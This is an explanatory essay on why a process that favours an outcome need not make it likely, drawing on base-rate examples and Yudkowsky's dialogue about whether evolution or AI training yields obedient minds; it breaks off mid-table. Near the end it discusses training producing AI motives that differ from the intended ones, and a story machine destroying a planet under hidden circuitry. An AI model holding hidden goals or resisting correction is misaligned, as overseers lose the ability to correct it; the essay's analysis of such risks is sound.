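# Filter Strength and Prior Probability: Why a Favoured Outcome Need Not Be a Likely One

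## What does it mean for a filter to favour an outcome?

A filter is any process that lets some outcomes through more often than others. Natural selection is a filter on organisms, since some kinds leave more descendants than others. A dog breeder is a filter on puppies, and a training method is a filter on the neural networks it could produce. A filter favours an outcome when it raises that outcome's probability relative to the alternatives, even slightly. Whether the outcome becomes likely depends on how strongly the filter favours it and how probable it was to begin with.

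People who argue about what sort of mind evolution or AI training will produce often leave out both of those quantities. They show that the process rewards some trait, such as kindness or obedience, and conclude that the mind will have it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, built a dialogue around this mistake in October 2025. Doctors make the same mistake with test results, and philosophers were warning against it decades ago. The medical version is the easiest one to learn the vocabulary from, because all the numbers are known.

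### Outcomes and their weights

The outcome space is the set of possible results under consideration. For four rolls of a die, it has 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 members. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Plausibility vs. probability, prior distributions, and the garden of forking paths* (2016) uses this example to distinguish plausibility from probability, which people confuse. If someone reports rolling 1, 4, 3, 6, that result is perfectly plausible, though its probability beforehand was 1 in 1,296. Any number of outcomes can be plausible at once, but they can't all be probable because the probabilities across the outcome space add up to 1.

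Counting the sequences gives the right answer here only because the die is fair. In general one needs a measure, which assigns a probability to each region of the outcome space. Suppose lead in the die makes six come up twice as often as any other face. Six then has probability 2/7 and each other face 1/7. Four sixes in a row is now the most probable sequence, sixteen times as probable as four ones, but its probability is only (2/7)⁴, or 16 in 2,401, which is about 0.7%. So the lead favours four sixes over every other sequence, even though more than 99% of four-roll trials would produce a different one.

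### A positive test for a rare disease

A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. A woman tests positive, and nothing else is known about her. How likely is she to have the disease?

The test is the filter, and a positive result counts as getting through. The target is the outcome whose probability we want to know, here that she is ill. A competitor is any other outcome that could get through, and the only one here is that she is healthy and the test misfired. The prior is the target's probability before we account for the filter, here 0.001. An outcome's pass rate is its probability of getting through, which is 1 for illness and 0.05 for health. The filter strength is the target's pass rate divided by the competitor's, 1/0.05 = 20. The posterior is the target's probability after we account for the filter.

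The sum is shortest in odds, the ratio of one probability to another. The prior odds of illness against health are 1 to 999, and the filter multiplies them by its strength:

posterior odds = filter strength × prior odds = 20 × 1/999 = 20/999

Odds of 20 to 999 correspond to a probability of 20/(20 + 999), just under 2%. Counting people gives the same figure. Among 100,000 people, 100 are ill and all of them test positive, while 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people also test positive. So 100 of the 5,095 people who test positive are ill.

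A filter's strength is often easier to state in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, because each bit doubles the odds. This test provides about 4.3 of the almost 10 bits needed to raise odds of 1 to 999 to even odds.

Medically trained people often get this question wrong. A *New England Journal of Medicine* blog post recounts that in 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked it of 60 Harvard medical students, residents and attending physicians. Eleven gave the right answer, 2%, and 27 said 95%. The question as worded left out how often the test catches the disease, and the 2% answer assumes that it nearly always does. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that a later group did little better in 2014, when only 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and students answered 2%. The people who said 95% had presumably just subtracted the 5% false-positive rate from 100%,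 which ignores how rare the disease is.

Others do use a prior, but a badly wrong one. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities* (title shortened) surveyed 414 family doctors about a case in which the evidence put the chance of breast cancer before any test at 0.2%. Their median guess was 10%. A filter of strength 20 turns a prior of 0.2% into a posterior of about 4%, but it turns a prior of 10% into 69%. Someone who starts from the wrong prior can therefore do the multiplication correctly and still end up confident of something improbable.

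How much a positive test result should worry someone depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the test. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* gives figures for a prenatal screen for chromosomal abnormalities. For mothers aged 20, where the abnormality affects 1 pregnancy in 1,000, a positive result means a 2% chance that it is present. For mothers aged 42, where the rate is 1 in 38, a positive result on the same test means a 34% chance. Both figures fit a filter strength of about 19.

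A stronger filter helps, but less than most people would guess. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* considers a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that again affects 1 in 1,000. The test's strength is 99, yet the odds after a positive result are still ten to one against illness. In *The probabilistic turn*, a book chapter, the philosopher Elliott Sober works through a similar case with a tuberculosis test that flags 96% of sick people and 2% of healthy people. The disease is still improbable after one positive result, but a second makes it probable because the two strengths multiply.

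| Case | Prior | Filter strength | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease test | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Prenatal screen, mother aged 20 | 1 in 1,000 | about 19 | 2% |
| Prenatal screen, mother aged 42 | 1 in 38 | about 19 | 34% |
| Tuberculosis test, one positive | 1 in 1,000 | 48 | 5% |
| Test that is 99% accurate both ways | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| Tuberculosis test, two positives | 1 in 1,000 | 48 × 48 = 2,304 | 70% |

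The multiplication in the last row is valid only if the two test results are independent among the sick and also among the healthy. If a harmless quirk in the blood of Susan, the patient in Sober's example, set off the first test, it will set off the second as well, and the second positive will add almost no evidence.

### Carnap's two senses of confirmation

Philosophers of science came to the same distinction by asking what it means for evidence to confirm a hypothesis. In the 1962 edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Rudolf Carnap separated two meanings of "confirmation". Fitelson's *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* quotes his definition of the first, confirmation as firmness: "How probable the hypothesis H is on the basis of the evidence E". The second, confirmation as increase in firmness, is how much E raises the probability of H.

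The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) expresses the two senses in symbols, where P(h) is the prior probability of a hypothesis and P(h|e) is its probability given the evidence. Evidence confirms h in the first sense when P(h|e) is greater than ½, and in the second when P(h|e) is greater than P(h). In the entry's example, a positive test for a rare disease makes the disease more probable but leaves its probability below ½, so the test confirms the disease only in the second sense. The same result lowers the probability of good health, from 99.9% to 98% in the textbook case, but good health remains far more likely than disease. To favour an outcome is to confirm it in Carnap's second sense, whereas expecting it requires confirmation in the first.

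The two senses also differ when there are several rivals. At most one of a set of incompatible hypotheses can have a probability above ½, but evidence can raise the probabilities of many of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an infection that antibiotics fail to cure. The failure discredits bacteria as the cause and so gives some support to each of several viral diagnoses, although the patient may well have only one of them. A doctor can correctly say that the failure favours influenza and also that it favours some other virus. Similarly, a process that favours one outcome may also favour its rivals.

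The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the distinction "extremely fundamental" and yet "sometimes unnoticed". Fitelson observes that even Carnap tended to slide from one sense to the other in his early work, and that he devoted almost the whole book to firmness.

Philosophers disagree about how to measure an increase in firmness. The obvious measure is the posterior minus the prior. For the prenatal screen, this gives about 0.02 for the younger mother and 0.31 for the older, even though both took the same test. Fitelson prefers the logarithm of the ratio P(e|h)/P(e|not-h), partly because it reaches its maximum whenever the evidence proves the hypothesis, however probable the hypothesis already was. For the disease test, the base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the filter's strength in bits. It does not depend on the prior, so it is the better measure for discussing the filter and the prior separately.

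### Gremlins in the attic

Sober's best-known example concerns a noise overhead. If gremlins are bowling in the attic, there will very probably be noise, but hearing noise does not make it probable that gremlins are bowling. Statisticians call the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis the "likelihood" of the hypothesis. The term is unfortunate because likelihood and probability mean the same thing in ordinary English. The gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood in the statistical sense, even though it is very improbable.

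Under the law of likelihood, a name that *The probabilistic turn* takes from Ian Hacking, evidence E favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 if and only if P(E|H1) is greater than P(E|H2). Suppose that bowling gremlins always make a noise and that mice make one on one night in ten. A noise tonight favours gremlins over mice and multiplies the odds of gremlins to mice by ten, but gremlins remain very improbable because their prior odds were close to zero.

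Sober considers a card player who receives an ace. Under the law of likelihood, the ace favours the hypothesis that the whole deck consists of aces over the hypothesis that the deck is normal by a factor of 13, since the probability of drawing an ace is 1 under the first and 4/52 under the second. Some readers take this seemingly absurd result as an objection to the law. Sober replies that the player's doubts about an all-ace deck come from what she knew before she saw the card, whereas the law measures only what the card contributes. She was right to think the all-ace deck improbable beforehand, and she still is after seeing the ace, unless she has some reason to suspect the dealer.

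A filter's strength depends on how often it lets X through compared with X's competitors, so X's pass rate alone does not show whether the filter is strong. The gremlins and the disease both have pass rates close to 1, yet neither comes out probable. A filter can also be strong when the pass rates are low. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design*, describe an urn in which either 10% or 1% of the balls are green. Someone draws ten balls and seven are green. This result is very unlikely on either hypothesis, with a chance of about 9 in a million even if 10% of the balls are green. But it is several million times more probable on that hypothesis than on the other, so it is a very strong filter between the two.

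The word "favour" has two meanings. Sober points out that a weather forecaster who says that today's conditions favour snow tomorrow means that snow is more probable than no snow. This ordinary use of the word concerns posterior probabilities. In the law of likelihood, "favour" refers to a comparison of pass rates. A writer can show that a filter favours an outcome in the sense of pass rates, then use the same word to mean that the outcome is more probable.

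Likelihoodists would stop at the second kind. They hold that nobody can objectively justify a prior for many scientific hypotheses, so scientists should report which hypothesis the evidence favours, not how probable each hypothesis is. Someone might well take the same view of priors over possible minds. But a person who declines to name a prior can say only that selection favours a trait and by how much, which is not enough reason to expect that trait.

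### The mistaken inference

Set out in three lines, the mistake looks like this:

- The process favours X.
- So X is what to expect.
- Missing premise: the process favours X strongly enough to overcome the odds against it.

The first line may be true, and it often took real work to establish, which is part of the temptation. To someone who has shown in detail how natural selection would reward honesty, or how training would reward obedience, that causal explanation feels like a prediction.

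People also judge minds by how well a description fits. Sober retells an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. Well over half of their subjects thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The description favours feminism in the sense that it suits a feminist bank teller better than it suits most bank tellers, and the subjects seem to have reported that fit when asked about probability.

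The competitors are also hard to see when the outcome is a mind. A doctor who doubts a positive result can look up how common the disease is, and can easily imagine the healthy people whom the test flags by mistake. There is no record of the minds that evolution or a training run might have produced instead. The competitors to "a mind with trait X" are all the other minds that could have passed the filter, and they are hard to imagine because most people who reason about minds know only their own kind well, which has the trait. Sober describes a similar difficulty with scientific theories. To say how probable the 1919 eclipse observations were if general relativity is false, we would have to average over all the alternatives to it, weighted by their probabilities, including those that no physicist has thought of yet.

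## Where does the argument come from, and what does it claim?

*On Fleshling Safety: A Debate by Klurl and Trapaucius* is a dialogue of about 23,000 words by Yudkowsky, who asks readers to treat it as nonfiction in the form of a story. The characters' names rearrange those of Trurl and Klapaucius, the robot inventors in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. Klurl and Trapaucius are also robots, Constructors who build space stations and other wonders for hire, and they argue about what kind of mind evolution would produce on a distant planet.

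### A planet of fleshlings

Billions of years ago, Trapaucius released a simple self-copying chemical into the ocean of an otherwise uninteresting planet. An old legend held that creatures of flesh had built the first machines, and he wanted to see whether such creatures could arise on their own. When he returned, 20,000 years ago, he found animals that made handaxes and bows. He calls them fleshlings, and the reader soon recognises them as humans. He tells Klurl about them over a drink, and Klurl insists on leaving for the planet at once.

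On the way they debate what fleshlings can do. Trapaucius is sure that fleshlings can't have built nuclear weapons, because their hands are weak, their lives are short and they can't multiply large numbers in their heads. Klurl answers that intelligent creatures would look for a way around each obstacle. When the two arrive, they find thousands of nuclear weapons mounted on missiles.

The second debate, by far the longest, is about what fleshlings want. It begins with whether to arrive with the ship's shields up, which would use a lot of fuel. Trapaucius thinks that would be a waste. He says the fleshlings will gratefully hand over half of their precious metals once he proves that he created life on the planet, and by the middle of the debate he expects nine-tenths.

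Trapaucius's confidence comes from korrigibility, a disposition to accept correction from one's maker. Machine parents build it into their children to be able to repair design mistakes later. Every machine has it, and to Trapaucius it seems the natural way for any mind to work. He reasons that whoever makes a thing decides what it is for, so a creature that learns its maker's purpose will adopt that purpose. Klurl replies that a mind might not care what its designer wanted.

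Trapaucius's evidence is that he saw young fleshlings learn from their parents and obey them at least some of the time. He attributes their disobedience to error, which he expects from creatures so bad at arithmetic. Klurl suggests that he may instead have seen love for relatives who share one's genes, a habit of copying one's parents, and respect for what they know. A child with those three instincts would also obey some of the time, but might feel no urge to give iridium to a stranger in a spaceship. Korrigibility, by contrast, means always obeying, because it is built in so that the child doesn't decide each time whether its parent knows best. If Trapaucius treats every disobedient child as a malfunction, no amount of disobedience can count against his theory.

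In the terms of the disease test, korrigibility is the target, the mixture of love, imitation and respect is a competitor, and evolution is the filter.

### Trapaucius's arguments and Klurl's answers

Whenever Klurl mentions other minds that evolution might have made, Trapaucius protests that selection isn't random. He argues that evolution had nearly the same problem to solve as a machine parent, since in both cases the young know less than their elders, so it should have found nearly the same solution. Klurl agrees that selection isn't random and that the problems are somewhat alike, but he points out that biologists once used this reasoning to predict, wrongly, that foxes would evolve to spare rabbits. He also compares evolution to a text generator trained on Shakespeare's letter patterns, which does far better than random typing but never produces a play. Later he imagines a young machine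 that has to roll through a maze. It sends its wheels an alternating string of ones and zeros and expects to succeed because the string isn't random, but most non-random strings don't lead through the maze either.

Trapaucius then suggests that evolution, unlike an ideal search, modifies designs that already work, so it might have arrived at korrigibility because that was a small step from some earlier design. Klurl accepts that evolution may be biased in this way, but sees no reason why the bias should favour korrigibility. Evolution would be more likely to reach whatever designs were nearby, and Trapaucius hasn't shown which designs those were.

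Trapaucius has a better argument from survival. He argues that young fleshlings who ignored their parents would walk off cliffs, so the lineages that lasted must be the ones whose young listened. Klurl says, "I have agreed over and over again that it is a filter", but he disputes its strength. A child who loves its mother, copies her and assumes that she knows about cliffs will also stay away from the edge. If that child survives as often as a korrigible one, the two pass rates are equal and the filter strength between them is 1, or zero bits. Survival may still be a very strong filter against children who heed nobody. Trapaucius keeps comparing korrigible children with these, so he overestimates how much survival favours korrigibility.

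Klurl adds that minds also had to pass an earlier filter, because blind mutation had to be able to reach them, and he thinks korrigibility's competitors would do at least as well there. He tells Trapaucius that a good case would show that only korrigibility gets through the filters or, failing that, that its advantage over its best competitors outweighs their number. A ten-to-one advantage over each competitor is not enough when there are a thousand of them.

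Trapaucius looks briefly worried, then remembers that fleshlings talk, so their culture might have invented korrigibility even if biology failed to make them korrigible. Klurl asks how culture would lead to that result in particular. Trapaucius hasn't thought of an argument yet, but he is already more confident because he expects to think of one shortly.

The joke misuses the sound rule that someone who knows tomorrow's evidence will raise their confidence should raise it today. Trapaucius will find an argument for korrigibility because he is looking for one, and he would find one whether or not fleshlings were korrigible, so finding it is no evidence that they are. Klurl asks why he doesn't instead look for reasons why culture would produce love and respect. With equal effort, he would presumably find those too.

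### "Any one of those complications"

Trapaucius next appeals to how complicated the world is. Suppose Klurl is right 90% of the time. Reality has many more than ten complications, so Klurl is almost certainly wrong somewhere. Trapaucius concludes from this that the fleshlings are almost certainly korrigible.

The first half of this is fair. If Klurl's case had ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With fifty steps, it would be about 0.5%. But a mistake in Klurl's reasoning means only that fleshlings differ in some way from his picture of them, and they could differ in any direction. Klurl points out that there are far more possible outcomes than complications, so even one complication is unlikely to single out korrigibility. If one did, others might push towards different outcomes. A filter that bends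 slightly towards korrigibility isn't enough, he says, because "it must outbend all the other filters that bend any other way".

To illustrate outbending with invented numbers, suppose that survival favours korrigibility over the mixture of love, imitation and respect by 4 to 1, while ease of mutation favours the mixture by 16 to 1. If the two filters act independently, their strengths multiply, so the odds of korrigibility against the mixture change by a factor of 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, a net loss of two bits (two gained from survival and four lost to ease of mutation). Even if Trapaucius proved that survival favours korrigibility, the two filters together would still lower its odds against the mixture.

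Klurl compares his friend to a child who won't clean its room because the world is complicated and some complication might get the room cleaned. Trapaucius defends the child, arguing that someone in the galaxy may be willing to pay for the cleaning, so no simple argument that the room will stay dirty can be strictly correct. Klurl grants this but replies that the room still stays dirty.

Trapaucius then asks whether Klurl could be using complications in the same way, to talk himself into believing that the fleshlings will refuse. Klurl says no, because his prediction covers far more of the possible minds. Without any filters or complications, most possible minds wouldn't give Trapaucius their metals. Korrigibility therefore needs a filter to make it likely, but "something other than korrigibility" is likely without one.

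Much depends on this answer, and it is less secure than Klurl makes it sound. He assumes that korrigible minds have a small share of the probability before any filter applies. Counting minds can't settle whether that is true, just as counting sequences of rolls doesn't give the right odds for a loaded die. Klurl tells Trapaucius that the measure over the possibilities matters, not their number, but he never says how he arrived at his measure.

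In the last part of the debate, Trapaucius falls back on a general trust in the universe. He argues that his meals go into his digestive processor and his customers' payments reach his account, so the galaxy is evidently a normal, comfortable place, and fleshlings will have normal, comfortable emotions. Klurl wonders why anyone in such a galaxy pays them to build space stations. He thinks a strong filter produces each of these regularities, since even the ship's atoms hold together only because physical law leaves them so little freedom. Machine children are reliably korrigible because their parents lay out the circuits and check the design, which nobody has done for fleshlings. The friends don't agree, but Klurl pays for the shields.

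### What a customer can predict

Klurl thinks designs and minds can sometimes be predicted, and he uses the two Constructors' own trade to explain when. A customer who hires them can't predict where they will put any given metal tile, and they would be disappointed if the customer could. But the customer can confidently predict that visitors will enjoy the finished station and that it won't throw them into the nearest sun. Trapaucius remarks that the Constructors could throw visitors into the sun inside protective bubbles. Klurl replies that they would do so only for a viewing lodge, not if the customer had ordered a transit station for busy travellers.

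The customer can make this prediction because the Constructors choose designs for their effect on visitors. They reject any plan that would kill or bore people, even if its arches are good, and keep searching until they find one that pleases. Their filter is therefore extremely strong on the one property the customer cares about, but it leaves almost every other property unconstrained.

Trapaucius is delighted with the station example. He says he too can predict an effect without knowing the details, since he expects fleshlings to obey without knowing the order of the letters in their DNA. Klurl replies that this would need a filter on the DNA as strong as the one the two of them apply to titanium. Evolution filters for leaving descendants, so an outsider who had never seen a gene could predict that fleshlings would be good at finding food and raising young. But whether they would rewrite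 their own desires at a visiting robot's request had almost no effect on who left descendants, so the example doesn't support his prediction that they will obey.

### Three earlier posts

Yudkowsky had been putting parts of this argument together since 2008, when he published *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a blog post that describes a map of possible minds. All humans fit inside a tiny dot. Around the dot is a region of minds that are smarter than ours but still recognisably people, and around that is a region of everything such people might grow into. The rest of the map holds even stranger minds. He argues that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question because the term, like a word for everything that isn't a duck, covers nearly the whole map.

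The post also makes an arithmetic argument about the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that all of them do something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does it has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* restates the idea with a billion yes-or-no design choices, and adds that one can still reason about what most minds would do.

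The dialogue takes its competing designs from this post, along with the explanation that people overlook them because they put themselves in the other mind's place and ask what they would do there. But the arithmetic only counts designs and doesn't assign them probabilities. That is enough to refute Trapaucius's opening claim, that any living thing has an instinct to accept correction from its creator, because a claim about all minds is false if there is a single exception. It doesn't refute his later claim, that natural selection would probably produce such an instinct on this planet, however many exceptions there are among other possible minds.

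Phil Goetz, a reader of the post, accepted that the space of minds is very large but objected to part of the argument for it. Yudkowsky had pointed out that people and petunias share the enzyme ATP synthase, almost unchanged after two billion years, and said that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Goetz answered that every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play. One shared component is weak evidence that two things are alike overall. How far apart two minds are on the map therefore depends on what one compares, and the post gives no rule for choosing.

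In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky described how people come to pick the wrong target. Someone predicting what evolution will do starts with a solution that appeals to humans, then looks for a reason why evolution would produce it. The reason is usually poor, because evolution's candidates aren't generated according to human taste. In the dialogue, Klurl accordingly advises clearing one's mind of any solution that seems pleasing or natural before asking what an alien process would produce.

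*Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009) is about singling out one possibility for attention without enough evidence to justify it. Yudkowsky imagines a detective who has no clues to a murder in a city of a million people and proposes discussing whether a certain named resident did it. Nobody can rule the man out, but picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, and the detective has none. Klurl makes the same complaint when Trapaucius begins by asking whether fleshlings are korrigible. Klurl compares this question to demanding a reason why a random series of bits wouldn't come out as one particular string. The string he recites has 20 digits, so the odds against it are also about a million to one.

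Unlike the detective, who has no theory of why that resident would be guilty, Trapaucius has a theory that is partly right, which makes his mistake harder to see. The dialogue's main advance on the three posts is that Klurl accepts that the selection pressure exists and then asks how much it raises the probability of the outcome it favours.

### Objections to the dialogue

The story leaves open who was right about obedience. The Constructors find that fleshlings write at enormous length about doing whatever their Creator wants, and Trapaucius declares victory. Klurl suspects fleshlings stretched their feelings about parents and elders into devotion to an imagined super-parent, and doubts they would recognise Trapaucius as that parent. After the two leave, humans race to build intelligent machines. A device then destroys the surface of the planet. Trapaucius had buried it on his first visit,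 while controlled by circuitry he didn't know he had. When he returns for his metals, he finds ash.

Some readers thought that Yudkowsky had rigged the dialogue in Klurl's favour. The commenter Veedrac complained that Klurl makes narrow guesses with little justification, and that they turn out to be correct because Yudkowsky modelled the planet on Earth. Veedrac also questioned why sharpened stones should alarm Klurl so much more than beaver dams or spider webs. In a parody Veedrac wrote, one character fears that a machine will produce the number 8,888,888,888 next, another gives worse and worse reasons why it won't, and then the number appears. Veedrac thought the dialogue encouraged readers to forget that refuting bad reasons for doubting a claim is not evidence for the claim.

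Veedrac also accused Yudkowsky of generalising from fictional evidence, a phrase Yudkowsky himself had coined. LessWrong, the forum where he posted the dialogue, has an entry titled *generalization from fictional evidence* that defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements made up for a story, and traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains about people who bring up the *Terminator* films when they hear about advanced AI.

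Another reader defended the dialogue by arguing that Klurl is attacking only overconfidence. Klurl offers love, imitation and respect as one hypothetical example among a billion, and says it is sometimes better to answer "I don't know". On this reading, his lucky guesses are there because people can easily check them against real life, and the argument doesn't depend on them. The same reader pointed out that a story can illustrate a point fairly when it shows what usually happens, as when a character takes a woodworking class and then manages to build a table. A story in which a character prays and then wins the lottery is misleading because that outcome is rare. A dispute about the dialogue's fairness is therefore largely a dispute about how evolved minds tend to turn out.

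This defence covers part of what Klurl says. To show that Trapaucius is overconfident, Klurl needs only a competitor that passes the filter about as well as korrigibility, and human families provide one outside the fiction. But he goes further than "I don't know" when he says that korrigibility is unlikely even after selection, and that Trapaucius is trying to raise a trillion tons with less than a thousand tons of lift. Those are claims about quantities that neither of them has measured, and Trapaucius never thought to study what fleshlings want.

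A reader who admired Klurl's statement that the filter is "not quantitatively strong enough" asked for a numerical justification grounded in reality, because without one an opponent can reply that the filter looks strong enough to him. Another commenter thought that both machines were overconfident, in opposite directions. This commenter argued that Klurl had roughly guessed what fleshlings feel about their parents, so evolution can't be as unpredictable as he implies, and that those feelings resemble korrigibility closely enough that its probability shouldn't be astronomically small. This is a good objection because Klurl made his guess by working out what selection on shared genes would reward, so he relied on a filter himself and found it informative.

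As one reader noticed, Trapaucius also had better grounds for trusting in a safe galaxy than Klurl admitted. Machine civilisation had a long record of surviving new intelligences, and the hidden circuitry that destroyed Earth was a systematic cause of that survival. The record was good evidence that machines would be safe but no evidence that fleshlings would be obedient, because the circuitry protected machines without making anyone obey.

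Yudkowsky said in the comments that he was writing for some people concerned with AI risk who, he thought, still hadn't grasped that training an AI on examples doesn't determine the motives it ends up with. They answer that training gives the AI a reason to have the right motives, and that the training procedure doesn't pick a mind at random, much as Trapaucius says of evolution. One commenter found Trapaucius a poor stand-in for such people. Those who trust Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, claim that Anthropic's training succeeded in aiming at one particular behaviour, following instructions, which the model had already learned about from human writing. They don't claim that obedience is natural to every mind. No character in the dialogue makes their claim, which is about a specific strong filter.

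A commenter named mint yolk reversed Yudkowsky's remark, arguing that someone who fears AI might equally say that training gives a system a reason to develop coherent motives of its own and doesn't pick them at random. Anyone who predicts one particular dangerous motive has to show that the filter is strong enough, just as Trapaucius does. It is easier to predict only that the motives will differ somehow from the intended ones, for the reason Klurl gave about the room that stays dirty, but that prediction doesn't establish how much the difference would matter.

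## How strong must a filter be to make an outcome likely?

The disease test had only one competitor, so multiplying the odds once gave the answer. A mind has many possible competitors, and the calculation then needs one more step. Multiply each outcome's prior by its pass rate, which gives the probability that the outcome would come up and also get through. Then divide the target's product by the total for all outcomes, the target included:

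posterior of target = (target's prior × target's pass rate) ÷ (sum of prior × pass rate over every outcome)

For the disease test, this is 0.001 × 1 divided by (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05), just under 2% as before.

The formula is easier to use after dividing top and bottom by the target's product. Let w be a competitor's prior divided by the target's prior, so that a competitor three times as probable as the target beforehand has a weight of 3. Let s be the filter strength against that competitor. Then

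posterior of target = 1 ÷ (1 + w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

with one fraction for each competitor. The target is more likely than not exactly when the fractions add up to less than 1. If the filter is equally strong against every competitor, its strength has to exceed their combined weight. In the disease test the combined weight was 999 and the strength was 20.

Filters are often much stronger against some competitors than against others, which makes the average strength a poor guide to how likely the target is. Suppose there are 1,000 competitors, each with the same prior as the target, and the filter has a strength of a million against 999 of them and 2 against the last. The 999 together add about 0.001 to the bottom of the fraction and the last one adds 0.5, so the target's probability is 67%. Raising the million to a billion would change this very little, but raising the 2 to a 4 would bring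 it to 80%.

### Ten to one against a thousand

Klurl offers Trapaucius two sets of numbers. In the first, selection favours korrigibility by 10 to 1 over each of 1,000 good competitors, and Klurl says that this leaves it with a 1% chance. He doesn't mention that he needs an assumption about priors to get there. If korrigibility and each competitor start out equally probable, at 1 in 1,001, then

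posterior = 10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) = 10/1,010, or about 1%

Each competitor ends up with a probability of 1/1,010, about 0.1%. Korrigibility is now ten times as probable as any other single outcome, which makes it the best one to bet on, but there is still a 99% chance that the fleshlings turn out some other way. Someone deciding whether to raise the shields should therefore assume that the fleshlings will not be korrigible.

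The result depends on the priors. If korrigibility began with 100 times the weight of each competitor, the same filter would raise its probability to 1,000/(1,000 + 1,000), or 50%. If it began with a tenth of each competitor's weight, its probability would end at 0.1%. Trapaucius could therefore rescue his prediction with the same filter if he could justify a large enough prior. Klurl's 10 to 1 could also mean the final odds of korrigibility against each competitor, with priors already included. The 1% would then follow without assuming equal priors, but Trapaucius would have to defend the 10 to 1 as a claim about both priors and selection.

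In Klurl's second case there are only ten good competitors, and the filter favours korrigibility by a trillion to one over the best of them. With equal priors, the chance that korrigibility loses is at most ten in a trillion. Klurl says the Constructors' own filter on space-station designs works this way.

The first filter has a strength of 10, or about 3.3 bits. Bringing one target level with 1,000 equally weighted competitors takes about 10 bits, so this filter is 6.6 bits short of even odds. Making korrigibility 99% likely would take about 6.6 bits beyond even odds, or 16.6 bits in all. The trillion-to-one filter supplies 40 bits in a case where even odds require 3.3.

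A filter only as strong as the number of competitors gives the favoured outcome an even chance. Yudkowsky (2007) showed this in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* with a lottery that has 131,115,985 possible tickets. A black box always beeps for the winning combination and also beeps for one losing combination in four, so it supplies two bits of evidence. Someone who tries every combination on one box will hear it beep for the winner and for about 33 million losers. If the player has enough independent boxes for a combined strength of 131 million to one, on average one loser still sets them all off along with the winner, and the player cannot tell which of the two tickets will win. Fourteen boxes, or 28 bits, raise the chance of winning to about two in three, and the player needs seventeen to pass 99%.

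Yudkowsky also describes a player who stops at the first combination to set off ten boxes in a row, reasoning that a losing combination would do so only once in a million tries. The player is right about the rate, but there are so many losing combinations that well over a hundred of them would also set off all ten.

### Measuring a whole process in bits

Trapaucius might answer that natural selection is powerful enough to have produced eyes and wings, so 17 bits should be easy for it. Whether that helps him depends on what "powerful" means. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring a process's power in bits. To calculate it, we rank outcomes by how well they serve the process's goal, then add up the probabilities that all outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached would have had without the process. The optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of one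 over that total. If only one random arrangement in 1,024 would have been at least as good, the process has exerted 10 bits.

This is a different quantity from filter strength, but the two are connected. The bottom of the general formula is the filter's overall pass rate, meaning the share of the whole outcome space that it lets through. No outcome has a pass rate above 1, so

posterior of target ≤ target's prior ÷ overall pass rate

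A filter that lets through one design in 1,024 can multiply the probability of any particular design by at most 1,024. If korrigibility had a prior of one in a million, such a filter could raise it to at most about 0.1%, even if every korrigible creature got through.

A filter raises the probability of every outcome that always passes by the same factor. A process can therefore exert a huge number of bits of selection without favouring one such outcome over another. Trapaucius needs to know how many of evolution's bits separate korrigible creatures from creatures that survive for other reasons.

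Some readers of the 2008 post thought the measure was flawed. One compared it to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose any real optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, and someone finds an outcome at the 10-bit level. That outcome had a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without an optimiser, but it is still evidence against one, because an optimiser would have done far better. The objection is correct, and it applies to anyone who treats an unlikely result as proof of a particular cause without asking how likely the result was under that cause. Another reader complained that the number mostly reflects the size of the problem and ignores how many attempts the process needed.

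The answer also depends on the measure one starts with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, uses a "default distribution", which can describe what would happen if the agent did nothing or if it took some default action. The two distributions may differ a great deal. Yudkowsky pointed out that people misjudge the starting probabilities when they solve a problem easily. The solution seems obvious to them, so they treat it as probable to begin with, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. Korrigibility seems obvious to Trapaucius in this way.

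### Applying the filter again

A weak filter can make an outcome likely if it acts often enough. If the rounds are independent, their strengths multiply, so their strengths in bits add. Suppose that in each round the target always passes and each of 1,000 equally weighted competitors has a 10% chance of passing. The target's advantage over each competitor is 100 to 1 after two rounds and 1,000 to 1 after three.

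The middle column of the table shows the target's probability after each independent round. The last column is for a filter whose rounds are correlated. A competitor has a 10% chance of passing the first round, then a 50% chance of passing each later round if it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Rounds | Target's probability, independent rounds | Target's probability, correlated rounds |
|---|---|---|
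| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 9% | 2% |
| Three | 50% | 4% |
| Four | 91% | 7% |

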